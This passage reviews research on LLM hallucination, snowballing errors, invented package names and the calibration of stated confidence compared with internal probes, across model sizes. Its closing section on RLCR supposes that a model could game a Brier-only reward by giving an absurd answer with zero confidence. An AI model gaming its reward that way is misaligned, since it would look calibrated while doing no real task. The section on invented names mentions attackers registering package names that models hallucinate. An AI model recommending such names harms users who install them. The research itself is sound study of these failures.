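In a long answer, a model's earlier mistakes become part of its input, so one false claim can lead to others, which researchers call *snowballing*. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that snowballing gets worse as models get larger. The study used Claude with web search to check the claims in long answers from three families of models, then used logistic regression to predict each claim's correctness from its position in the answer. These are the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++. The rates at the end follow from the starting rates and the relative rises.

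| Model | Hallucination rate at the start | Rate at the end | Relative rise | Slope (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 71.8% | 14% | 0.40 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 56.9% | 49% | 0.75 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 49.4% | 87% | 1.00 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 41.7% | 97% | 0.98 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 34.1% | 82% | 0.81 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 28.1% | 153% | 1.14 |

The claim that bigger models are less reliable rests on the relative rise, which is large for the 32B model partly because its starting rate is low. The absolute rise is 17 percentage points for the 32B model and 23 for the 4B model. The slope, which doesn't divide by the starting rate, increases up to 4B and then shows no steady trend. At both the start and the end of an answer, each model hallucinates less than the next smaller one.

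A rise within an answer doesn't prove snowballing either, because a model may mention the best-known facts first. Chakrabarti therefore also compared claims that followed an unsupported claim with claims that followed a supported one. The comparison used only answers that contained both kinds, to reduce the effect of hard topics.

| Model | Hallucination rate after a supported claim | After an unsupported claim | Ratio |
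|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 |

The ratio grows with model size, but the difference between the two rates stays at about 0.2 from 1.7B upwards. An unsupported claim thus raises the risk of another by about as much in the 8B model as in the 1.7B model, though from a lower starting rate. Neighbouring claims also tend to share a topic, so part of the difference may come from obscure subtopics rather than the earlier mistake.

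Chakrabarti tried to show a causal effect by using a larger model to change the model's next-token probabilities. In one experiment, which changed them only between two consecutive false claims, the second claim was no longer false in 21% to 60% of cases. But the experiment used answers whose second claim was already known to be false, so resampling them without any change would also have made some of those claims true. For Qwen3 8B, 61% to 67% of the second claims were still false after the change, which is above the ordinary rate of 0.50 in the table, although the answers in the experiment may have been harder. A second experiment, which changed the probabilities wherever the larger model's predictions differed strongly, cut false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. That is a large effect, but it is stronger evidence that a larger model's guidance helps than that mistakes cause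 further mistakes.

When errors snowballed, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in the run. A detector that relies on disagreement between samples would therefore give weaker warnings about the follow-on errors, which were almost four times as common. The study did not test hidden-state probes on the follow-on errors. It also tested a signal based on how far the model's token probabilities differ from those of a larger model. The signal separated supported from unsupported text with an AUROC of 0.68 for Qwen3 0.6B and 0.71 for the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models, so by this measure the larger models' errors were no harder to detect.

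### Invented software packages

Size also changes which hallucinations a model produces. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 programming requests, nearly all impossible to fulfil as written. Some conflicted with known theory, such as a request to count the distinct items in an endless stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a plausible package or feature that does not exist. A third group included misspelled names of real packages. The table shows how often models produced code or claims with no basis.

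| Size of model | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent names | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks, but they still tended to accept invented names. When asked to use "dotenv-vault-lite", a JavaScript package that does not exist, DeepSeek-V3.2 (671 billion parameters) gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Of the 17 models, 16 made the same mistake. This is dangerous because an attacker can register a name that models often invent and wait for people to install it.

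The five large models are also newer, dating from 2025 and 2026, while the four small ones date from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison because they share a training recipe. The 20B and 120B versions both hallucinated on 46% of all requests. The larger one hallucinated slightly less often on theory (26% against 30%) and about as often on plausible names (80% against 79%). This suggests that some of the improvement between the size groups comes from newer training methods. MiniMax-M3, a 428B reasoning model, hallucinated on 31% of plausible names, much less than the others, so the problem isn't a fixed limit of language models.

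A likely explanation is that a model can work out from general principles that a task is impossible, but has to know what a package registry contains to be sure that a name is missing. Models caught 86% of the misspelled package names, which resemble real names they know, whereas correctly spelled invented names give them no such clue.

Two-thirds of the hallucinations came with no caveat to warn the user. The share with a caveat was 29% for the three models that hallucinated least and 4% for the two oldest. Looking up package names in a registry would catch many of those without a caveat, whatever the model's size, but it would miss ordinary working code that a model falsely describes as using the invented feature. Dasu and colleagues did not examine hidden states, so it is unknown whether a probe could have detected the inventions.

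### Supplied statements and a model's own errors

The falling error of truth probes is compatible with all this because a model's own errors are a different and harder test set. When a larger model has learned more facts, fewer of a truth probe's judgments are guesses, so its error falls. When the model answers questions itself, the same knowledge means it makes fewer mistakes. The remaining mistakes are about facts it hasn't learned or has learned wrongly, so its extra knowledge helps a detector less.

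False statements from a dataset can also be much easier to recognise than a model's natural mistakes. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained linear probes on pairs of true and hallucinated texts from three datasets and reached an average AUROC of 0.952 with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When Singh, Paudel and Roy tested a 0.5B reader, even that small model scored 0.999 on a dataset whose hallucinations came from swapping one name for another, but it scored 0.825 on answers that six language models had written.

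The two Llama models allow a rough comparison with the size law for truth probes on Qwen2.5, which predicts that probe error will fall by about 38% between 8B and 70B. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, the linear probe's error on the models' own long answers fell by only 9% on LongFact, 12% on HealthBench and 20% on LongFact++. It fell by 37% on TriviaQA, but that test kept only questions that a model got right in all five samples or wrong in all five, which removes many borderline cases. The slower improvement on long answers may partly reflect labelling mistakes, which set a minimum error for any probe.

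## How models state their confidence, and what size changes

A model's stated confidence is the number it writes when asked how sure it is. P(True) is the probability it assigns to the word "True" when asked whether an answer is correct.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had their base models answer open-ended questions and then judge whether each answer was true. The probability a model assigned to "true", called P(True), separated right answers from wrong ones better in larger models. It did so better still when a model saw several of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that in chat models trained with RLHF, the confidence the models stated was better calibrated than the probability they assigned to their answers.

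Results for stated percentages are less favourable in newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on MMLU. Each model rated its confidence in each of the four options separately, three of which were wrong. The table gives the ECE for post-trained models in their usual chat format.

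| Model | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.32 | 0.68 |

P(True) was better calibrated than the stated percentage in every model. It was also better calibrated in the larger model of each pair, and in Llama and Gemma its error was about half that in the smaller model. The calibration of the stated percentage improved less with size in Llama and Gemma, and got slightly worse in Qwen3.

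The errors are so large partly because only a quarter of the options were correct. A model that stated 93% for every option would have an ECE of 0.68 and a Brier score of 0.65. Qwen3 30B's scores were 0.68 and 0.64, so its percentages hardly distinguished right options from wrong ones. This doesn't contradict the results of Tian and colleagues, who asked models about the answers the models had chosen.

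### Post-training and the chat format

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. They measured the probability of each answer letter and found an average ECE of 0.06 for base models, 0.19 for post-trained models without the chat format and 0.22 with it. Post-training therefore accounts for most of the increase, which fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers and preference-tuned models are not.

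Post-training and the chat format together harmed calibration less in larger models. They raised the ECE by 0.10 in Llama 8B and 0.05 in Llama 70B, and by 0.36 in Gemma 4B and 0.14 in Gemma 27B. The base models' calibration differed little by size, except that Gemma 27B was worse than Gemma 4B. Comparing only chat models could therefore suggest that size improves calibration, when larger models may only lose less of it in post-training.

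The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The researchers put the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Putting it in the model's turn raised P(True) by 16 percentage points on average and the stated percentage by 18. Size had no consistent effect on this bias. For stated percentages, it fell from 8 points in Llama 8B to about 2 in Llama 70B, but rose with size from 20 to 35 points in Qwen3 and from 12 to 32 in Gemma.

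One suggested method is to present a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated percentages by 0.18 on average. Anything that lowered confidence would have produced some of that gain, because most of the options were wrong.

By contrast, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than base models on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions. Their prompt asked for brief reasoning, an answer and a confidence score in a fixed format, which base models are generally bad at following. That may explain part of the disagreement, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training made stated percentages worse too.

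### Few distinct numbers

Models use few of the available numbers when they state their confidence as a percentage. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on about 3,100 questions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were right. Overall, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08 for GPT-5.2 and 0.15 for Gemini.

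The AUROCs in the same study are less trustworthy. Gemini gave 68% of its answers a confidence of 100, and those answers were hardly more accurate than its answers overall (79% against 78%). Its AUROC could therefore be at most about 0.57, but the paper gives 0.79. Averaging over three datasets is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Some smaller models barely vary their confidence ratings. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its trivia answers, although only 57% were right. Because the ratings hardly varied, they barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554).

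The choice of rating scale makes a small difference. All the models Dai and Wang tested did somewhat better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on one of 0 to 100. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, ratings stayed clustered near the top instead of spreading over the new range.

### Where the number comes from

A model could work out its confidence when asked, by going back to the question and answer, or it could form an estimate while processing the answer and retrieve it later. Kumaran and colleagues found evidence for retrieval in Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating, ending in a colon. The hidden state at the line break can't reflect the request, because the request comes later.

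The researchers intervened at these tokens in several ways:

- They replaced the vectors of the answer tokens with averages, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break recovered part of it, most strongly at layer 25. Restoring the colon recovered nearly all of it, but only after layer 30.
- They copied the line break's hidden state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, and the stated confidence fell. The reverse swap raised it. The effects were larger than those of swaps between questions with similar confidence.
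- They stopped the colon from attending to the line break, using a shorter prompt. The rating changed on about 21% of questions, compared with about 10% when they blocked a neighbouring token instead. Stopping the colon from attending to the question and answer had no more effect than blocking that neighbour.

Together, these results suggest that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. The line break is probably one of several routes, since 21% is not far above 10% and blocking the line break had no effect when the prompt was longer. The researchers found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with more duplication between tokens, in the 24B reasoning model Magistral Small.

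The stored estimate also contains information beyond the answer's probability. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%.

A model can store an evaluation of its answer and still state too high a confidence in it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for components that inflate confidence in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. They took questions a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer in the prompt with the correct one. For each answer, they compared the output scores for high numbers (70 to 99) with those for low numbers (0 to 30). In some cases, the preference for high numbers was weaker for the correct answer than for the wrong one. They used these cases to trace which attention heads and MLP blocks raised the stated confidence.

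Most of the components that mattered were in the middle and late layers, and many were the same across three datasets. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers in these cases.

Changing ten of these components improved calibration on PopQA, a set of factual questions. In Qwen, the ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 and the Brier score from 0.430 to 0.130. In Llama, the ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.018 and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. But lowering every rating could produce much of this improvement. If Llama answered a fifth of the questions correctly, stating 20% every time would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. The results show that these components control the ratings, but are weaker evidence that the ratings became more informative about individual answers.

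Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, propose a different explanation for poor stated confidence. They trained two linear probes on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, one to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts and the other to predict its stated confidence. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation and the second up to 85%. The *cosine similarity* between the two probes' directions (1 if parallel, 0 if at right angles) stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the researchers conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately.

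Two probes can have directions at right angles and still give matching scores. Suppose two numbers in the hidden states always rose and fell together. A probe that used only the first number and a probe that used only the second would give matching scores on every question, although their cosine similarity would be 0. The two actual probes also used hidden states from different prompts, one for an answer and the other for a confidence rating.

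A second method, based on differences between averages, gave a less clear separation. The cosine similarity reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. The relation between the two signals depends on the prompt and the method, but the negative figure is a reason to ask for confidence separately.

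The evidence that the confidence direction controls the stated number is stronger. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B along its own version of this direction raised its average confidence on MMLU from 48.5% to 88.3%, and pushing it the other way lowered the average to 18.9%.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

An internal estimate of confidence can also affect whether a model answers. In the abstention experiment described earlier, pushing Gemma 3 27B's hidden states towards low confidence made it abstain much more often. Kumaran and colleagues estimated that 67% of the effect came from a shift in probability between the option to abstain and the real answers, and another 26% from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence. The 67% is unsurprising, because they built the push from the gap between those probabilities.

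The same study also tested GPT-4o without changing its hidden states. The model first answered 1,000 four-option questions and got 63.7% right. The researchers then repeated the questions but let the model abstain, which it did 56.6% of the time. Its rescaled answer probability from the first round predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or the other factors they tested. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was about 77%.

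But GPT-4o used this information poorly. When it chose to answer, it was right 69.1% of the time, only 5.4 points more than when it had to answer everything. Its answer probability had an AUROC of 0.90, which is high enough that keeping the same share of first-round answers, those with the highest probability, would have given an accuracy above 80%.

Stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for answer probability, although it was worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The decision to abstain therefore seems to depend on more than the probability of the answer. Models also differ in how often they abstain. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

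*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* also tests behaviour instead of self-reports. In its experiments, frontier models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong signs of assessing their own confidence and acting on it.

### Size across many models

Tao and colleagues studied 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. Larger models' stated confidence was generally better calibrated, and they ranked their answers better. Comparing Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B reduces the effect of differences in training. The 0.6B and 1.7B models were often close to guessing, while the 14B and 32B models did best. But the gains levelled off, and the 8B model was already competitive.

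They also had another language model judge how much doubt each answer's wording conveyed, through terms such as "probably". This worked better than a stated number in most models. Small models often ignored the requested format, and the judge treated those responses as uncertain. Many of them were wrong, so some small models misleadingly seemed to rank their answers better than large ones did.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the AUROC of stated confidence for 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions. It ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) instead let models keep or withdraw each answer. The score is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn, so a model that withdraws everything scores zero. The table lists the results in order of model size.

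| Models | Stated confidence (AUROC) | Withdrawal score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3: 1B, 12B, 27B | 0.498, 0.505, 0.565 | 18.3, 18.3, 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4: nano, mini, full | 0.582, 0.651, 0.649 | 17.1, 22.4, 27.7 |
| gpt-oss: 20B, 120B | 0.793, 0.800 | Not tested |
| Qwen3: 80B, 235B, Coder 480B | Not compared here | 30.1, 21.8, 11.2 |

Within these families, stated confidence improved slightly with size or stayed about the same. Differences between families were much larger, and the 20B gpt-oss model scored well above the full GPT-5.4. The withdrawal scores appear to follow three different size trends, but each trend is based on 90 questions and a single run, and the largest Qwen model is specialised for code. Cacioli has also reported a scoring error in an analysis of this test. Among the 20 models given both tests, doing well on one did not predict doing well on the other.

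The first version of the *Atlas* went further and argued that training matters more than scale. That argument relied on a score for gpt-oss-120B that was wrongly low because the software had inserted a confidence of 50 in 980 cases where it could not find a number in the model's response. Cacioli withdrew the argument. The model's corrected AUROC is 0.800, based on the 518 responses with a usable rating.

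A newer model may have a higher AUROC because it has become better at doubting its mistakes, or because it has stopped making the confident mistakes that lowered the older model's score. To separate these explanations, Cacioli took the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70 and checked how its successor did on them.

| Change of model | AUROC | Old errors corrected | Change in confidence on remaining errors |
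|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 82.6% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 35.0% | −7.9 points |

Gemma improved mainly by getting more answers right. Gemma 4's average confidence in its new mistakes was still 90.8. Cacioli interprets the Opus result as better monitoring, because Opus 4.5 was less confident in the errors it still made. But its confidence also fell by 7.8 points on the old errors it corrected. It may therefore have become better at recognising hard questions without being able to predict which of them it would get wrong.

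Newer frontier models still vary widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three students' exam answers to the writers' ages and genders. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. Five of the six models were not right more often when they were more confident. Three texts are too few to establish general calibration figures, but the results show that a recent model can still be badly overconfident on an unfamiliar task.

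### Shared estimates of difficulty

If a model's stated confidence reflects self-knowledge, it should match that model's own strengths and weaknesses. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this by asking 20 frontier models whether they could solve problems from six benchmarks and recording each answer as yes or no.

Two models can give different answers but still rank questions by difficulty in the same order. Suppose one model says yes only to an easy question, while another says yes to an easy and a medium question. Both could be using the same ranking with different cut-offs. Moran and Whiting therefore used a statistical method that treats each yes or no as a hidden score above or below a model's own cut-off, and estimates how closely the two models' hidden scores agree.

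On factual questions, a single shared ranking explained most of the variation. The models differed mainly in how readily they said yes, and Gemini models were the most confident. The pattern was less clear in mathematics and scientific programming, where the method's assumptions did not hold.

The researchers then compared models in pairs. If models could predict their own performance, one that said it could solve a problem should have done better on it than one that said it couldn't. The model that said it could hardly ever had an advantage beyond what its higher overall accuracy would predict. Mathematics was an apparent exception only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could.

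A single yes or no is a crude measure and could miss a small amount of individual self-knowledge. Still, the result fits the earlier two-model tests, in which a model's advantage at predicting its own success was slight. The models' verdicts also left some useful information unused. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that used surface features of the models' reasoning about their confidence predicted success better than the typical model's own verdict.

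Models also seem to judge their general ability poorly. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) reports that recent frontier models underestimated their capabilities in quick experiments from December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on an index of general capability. Letting models search the web and test themselves with code barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came when a model worked out how recent its training data was and inferred that it must be a newer model.

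Variengien suggests that models base these estimates on descriptions of older, weaker models in their training text. This would explain why the larger Claude model did not rate itself much above the smaller one, since both could have learned from similar descriptions of their predecessors. A model that underrates its general ability can still be overconfident on individual questions, for example by stating 95% confidence in a wrong answer.

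## Internal and stated self-knowledge compared across model sizes

Few studies test both a probe and stated confidence on the same questions in models of different sizes. Their results can seem to conflict because saying that one "improves faster" than the other can mean at least three things.

### Three meanings of "faster"

Take one confidence signal in a small model and in a large one. Its improvement could mean any of these:

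- gain in AUROC = AUROC(large) − AUROC(small)
- share of error removed = gain in AUROC / (1 − AUROC(small))
- gain in calibration = ECE(small) − ECE(large)

As model size increases, a probe's AUROC can rise by less than that of stated confidence, even while the probe closes a larger share of its gap to a perfect AUROC of 1. Calibration can show a different trend from both of these measures.

All three measures appear in an experiment by Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems. One version of each model learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, and wrote its confidence as a number. Another version had a *trained readout*. After its answer, this model had to produce one of two reserved tokens, H for high confidence or L for low, and its confidence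 was

c = σ(z_H − z_L)

where z_H and z_L are the output scores of the two tokens. Each output score is a linear function of the final hidden state, so the readout works much like a logistic answer probe on the last layer, except that the training also changes the model.

| From 1.7B to 8B | Stated confidence | Trained readout |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.782 to 0.820 | 0.905 to 0.933 |
| Gain in AUROC | 0.038 | 0.028 |
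| Share of error removed | 17% | 29% |
| ECE | 0.391 to 0.174 | 0.115 to 0.094 |
| Gain in calibration | 0.217 | 0.021 |

Stated confidence improved faster than the readout on the first and third measures, but more slowly on the second. These results come from single training runs, so they illustrate the disagreement between measures but do little to settle it. Over three runs, the 8B model's stated confidence averaged an AUROC of only 0.775, slightly below the 1.7B model's figure.

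The large gain in calibration is also misleading, because it probably came from higher accuracy rather than lower stated confidence. Accuracy rose from 46% for the 1.7B model to 72% for the 8B model. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Under that assumption, average stated confidence was 0.85 for the 1.7B model and 0.89 for the 8B model.

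### From 8B to 70B

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested their question-only probe on models of up to 70 billion parameters and also asked each model for the percentage chance that it would answer correctly. This is the most direct comparison available across models of very different sizes.

| Test set | Stated confidence, Llama 3.1 8B (AUROC) | Stated confidence, Llama 3.3 70B (AUROC) | Probe's lead at 8B | Probe's lead at 70B |
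|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.502 | 0.580 | 0.302 | 0.246 |
| People | 0.499 | 0.594 | 0.223 | 0.114 |
| Cities | 0.500 | 0.694 | 0.232 | 0.186 |
| Medals | 0.500 | 0.665 | 0.180 | 0.105 |
| Arithmetic | 0.623 | 0.913 | 0.235 | −0.078 |
| GSM8K | 0.540 | 0.598 | −0.006 | −0.099 |
| Average | 0.527 | 0.674 | 0.194 | 0.079 |

The probe's average AUROC rose by 0.03, from 0.722 to 0.753, while that of stated confidence rose by 0.15. The error of stated confidence fell by 31%, against 11% for the probe. Stated confidence improved more than the probe on every dataset but was still behind on average at 70B. The third measure isn't available for this probe because it only ranks questions.

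Much of the difference in speed comes from mathematics. The researchers trained the probe on trivia, and the direction it learned transferred slightly worse to arithmetic in the 70B model than in the 8B model. On the four factual datasets alone, error fell by similar amounts, 23% for the probe and 27% for stated confidence.

A bigger problem is that Llama 3.1 8B is a base model, while Llama 3.3 70B is post-trained and so was much more likely to understand the request, whatever its size. On four datasets, the 8B model's stated confidence was almost exactly at chance, and it may have given nearly the same number for every question.

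Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small post-trained models from companies other than Meta, averaged 0.60 for stated confidence and 0.74 for the probe over the six datasets. Compared with these averages, Llama 3.3 70B is 0.07 higher for stated confidence and 0.01 to 0.02 higher for the probe. Stated confidence still improves more than the probe, but by half as much as the two Llama models suggest. It also doesn't rise steadily with size, since a 32B DeepSeek model averaged 0.56, below both 7B models. Because the study includes only one 70B model, the result could be due to Llama 3.3 itself rather than its size.

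### Thousands of labels against none

A probe is trained on questions marked right or wrong, whereas a model asked to state its confidence as a percentage usually gets no such examples. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from this training rather than from its access to the model's internal activations.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared linear probes with output probabilities for judging answers and factual claims in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For GPT-J, the probe was more accurate than the output on all three datasets, by 71.0% to 50.4%, 88.6% to 84.1% and 62.5% to 61.8%. They found that the probes' advantage came largely from better calibration on uncertain answers. Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were common on only one dataset.

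They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-answer pairs, so its output, like the probe, had some supervision. The fine-tuned model's output beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two datasets and trailed it by 1.7 points on the third. This comparison favors the output instead, since fine-tuning can adjust every parameter while the probe learns one weight for each number in the hidden state. Still, it shows that a probe's lead over the output of a model that hasn't been fine-tuned is not by itself evidence of knowledge that the output can't express.

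Simple changes can sometimes make a model's output much more accurate. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Qwen3-0.6B accepted every conclusion, but moving the cut-off on its scores raised its accuracy to 81%, closing almost four-fifths of the gap to the probe's 90%. Using the median score as the cut-off worked just as well and required no labelled answers, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 82%, mostly by shifting all the scores towards the cut-off.

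The base 0.6B model already had the bias towards "YES", so post-training did not create it. The base 4B model did not have the bias. Between 0.6B and 8B, ranking error fell by 82% for the margin between the "YES" and "NO" scores and by 69% for the probe, so the output improved faster on this task by both AUROC measures. Accuracy when the model could write freely improved less smoothly, falling from 93% at 4B to 85% at 8B because 113 of the 8B model's 1,200 responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

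A model with some training in stating probabilities can rank its answers as well as a probe can. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested a version of Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning to forecast real events. Its stated probability had an AUROC of 0.758, and a probe on its hidden states had 0.756. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right only 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44% of the time. Since the two signals rank forecasts equally well, rescaling the stated probability with the labels used to train the probe might remove most of the difference in calibration on similar questions. On one set of questions from a different news source, however, the stated probability's AUROC fell to 0.587.

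The same study's two GLM models show how much depends on the measure.

| | GLM-4.7-Flash (smaller) | GLM-4.5-Air (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability, AUROC | 0.669 | 0.691 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.768 | 0.783 |
| Stated probability, ECE | 0.287 | 0.255 |
| Probe, ECE | 0.054 | 0.102 |

From the smaller model to the larger one, ranking error fell by between 6% and 7% for both the probe and the stated probability. Calibration improved slightly for the stated probability but got worse for the probe, perhaps because the researchers used a different kind of probe for each model. When they excluded forecasts whose reasoning had already revealed the answer or a probability, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.055 for the smaller model and 0.110 for the larger one. The lead appeared to widen with size, but only 423 of the smaller model's forecasts remained, and the probe's lead for that model was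 no longer statistically significant.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, come closest to giving both signals the same supervision. They trained a linear probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden state between its reasoning and its answer, using trivia questions. They also used trivia questions to fit a curve that converts the model's stated confidence into better probabilities. They then applied the probe and the curve, unchanged, to three other sets of factual questions.

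| Signal | ECE on trivia | Average ECE on the other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Stated confidence, rescaled on trivia | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| Probe | 0.015 | 0.056 |

On trivia, rescaling made stated confidence as well calibrated as the probe, but on the other sets it left an error about five times larger. The model answered 73% of the trivia questions correctly but only 26% of the others, so the rescaling curve, which was fitted to the easier questions, gave scores that were much too high for the harder ones. The probe's scores fell along with the model's accuracy. This is good evidence that training on labels doesn't by itself explain the probe's lead, although a linear probe can learn thousands of weights from its labels, while a rescaling curve can only adjust a single number.

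### Answer probability in vision-language models

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) reports that the gap between internal and stated confidence widens with model size. The study showed Qwen2-VL, which accepts images and text, 100 photographs of food in 19 versions, most of them degraded by blur, glare, darkness or similar faults. The model chose among four names for each dish. Ferdous measured internal confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, which comes from the model's output. A probe on the hidden states might have given different results.

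| Model | Answer probability (AUROC) | Stated confidence (AUROC) | Responses with a readable number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, full precision | 0.95 | 0.56 | 99% |
| 2B, 4-bit | 0.80 | 0.61 | 64% |
| 7B, 4-bit | 0.98 | 0.69 | 100% |

Between the two 4-bit models, which store their parameters less precisely to save memory, the AUROC gap between answer probability and stated confidence grows from 0.19 at 2B to 0.29 at 7B. But compression had badly damaged the 2B model's answer probability, so much of the apparent benefit of size may come from the 7B model tolerating compression better. The gap is larger in the full-precision 2B model (0.39) than in the 4-bit 7B model. From the first to the second, stated confidence gains more AUROC than answer probability (0.13 against 0.03), but the error of answer probability falls by a larger share (60% against 30%). A full-precision 7B model would allow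 a cleaner comparison, but Ferdous did not test one.

The AUROCs are also imprecise. The models were right about 90% of the time, so each version of the 100 photographs produced only about ten mistakes on average.

The full-precision 2B model's stated confidence was nearly constant but looked well calibrated. Its ECE was 0.011, better than the 0.053 for answer probability, though its AUROC was close to chance.

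If a model's stated confidence stays constant, it becomes miscalibrated when conditions change. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026), severe darkness cut the 2B model's accuracy to 22%, but its average stated confidence was still 0.87. Answer probability also barely changed, and its AUROC fell to 0.62. The 22% figure is doubtful because *Bigger or Cheaper?* reports 60% for the same model under the same degradation. That study also counted correct answers that ignored the requested format, which may explain the difference.

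### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning ignores the stated confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty based on the Brier score, in a method called RLCR. Let a be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. Then

reward = a − (q − a)²

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with a confidence of 0.9, but only −0.04 with a confidence of 0.2. If the answer has a chance μ of being right, the average reward is

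μ² − (q − μ)²

The model does best by stating q = μ, which gives an expected reward of μ². This grows with μ, so the model also benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term of the reward, only the Brier penalty would remain, and a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of zero.

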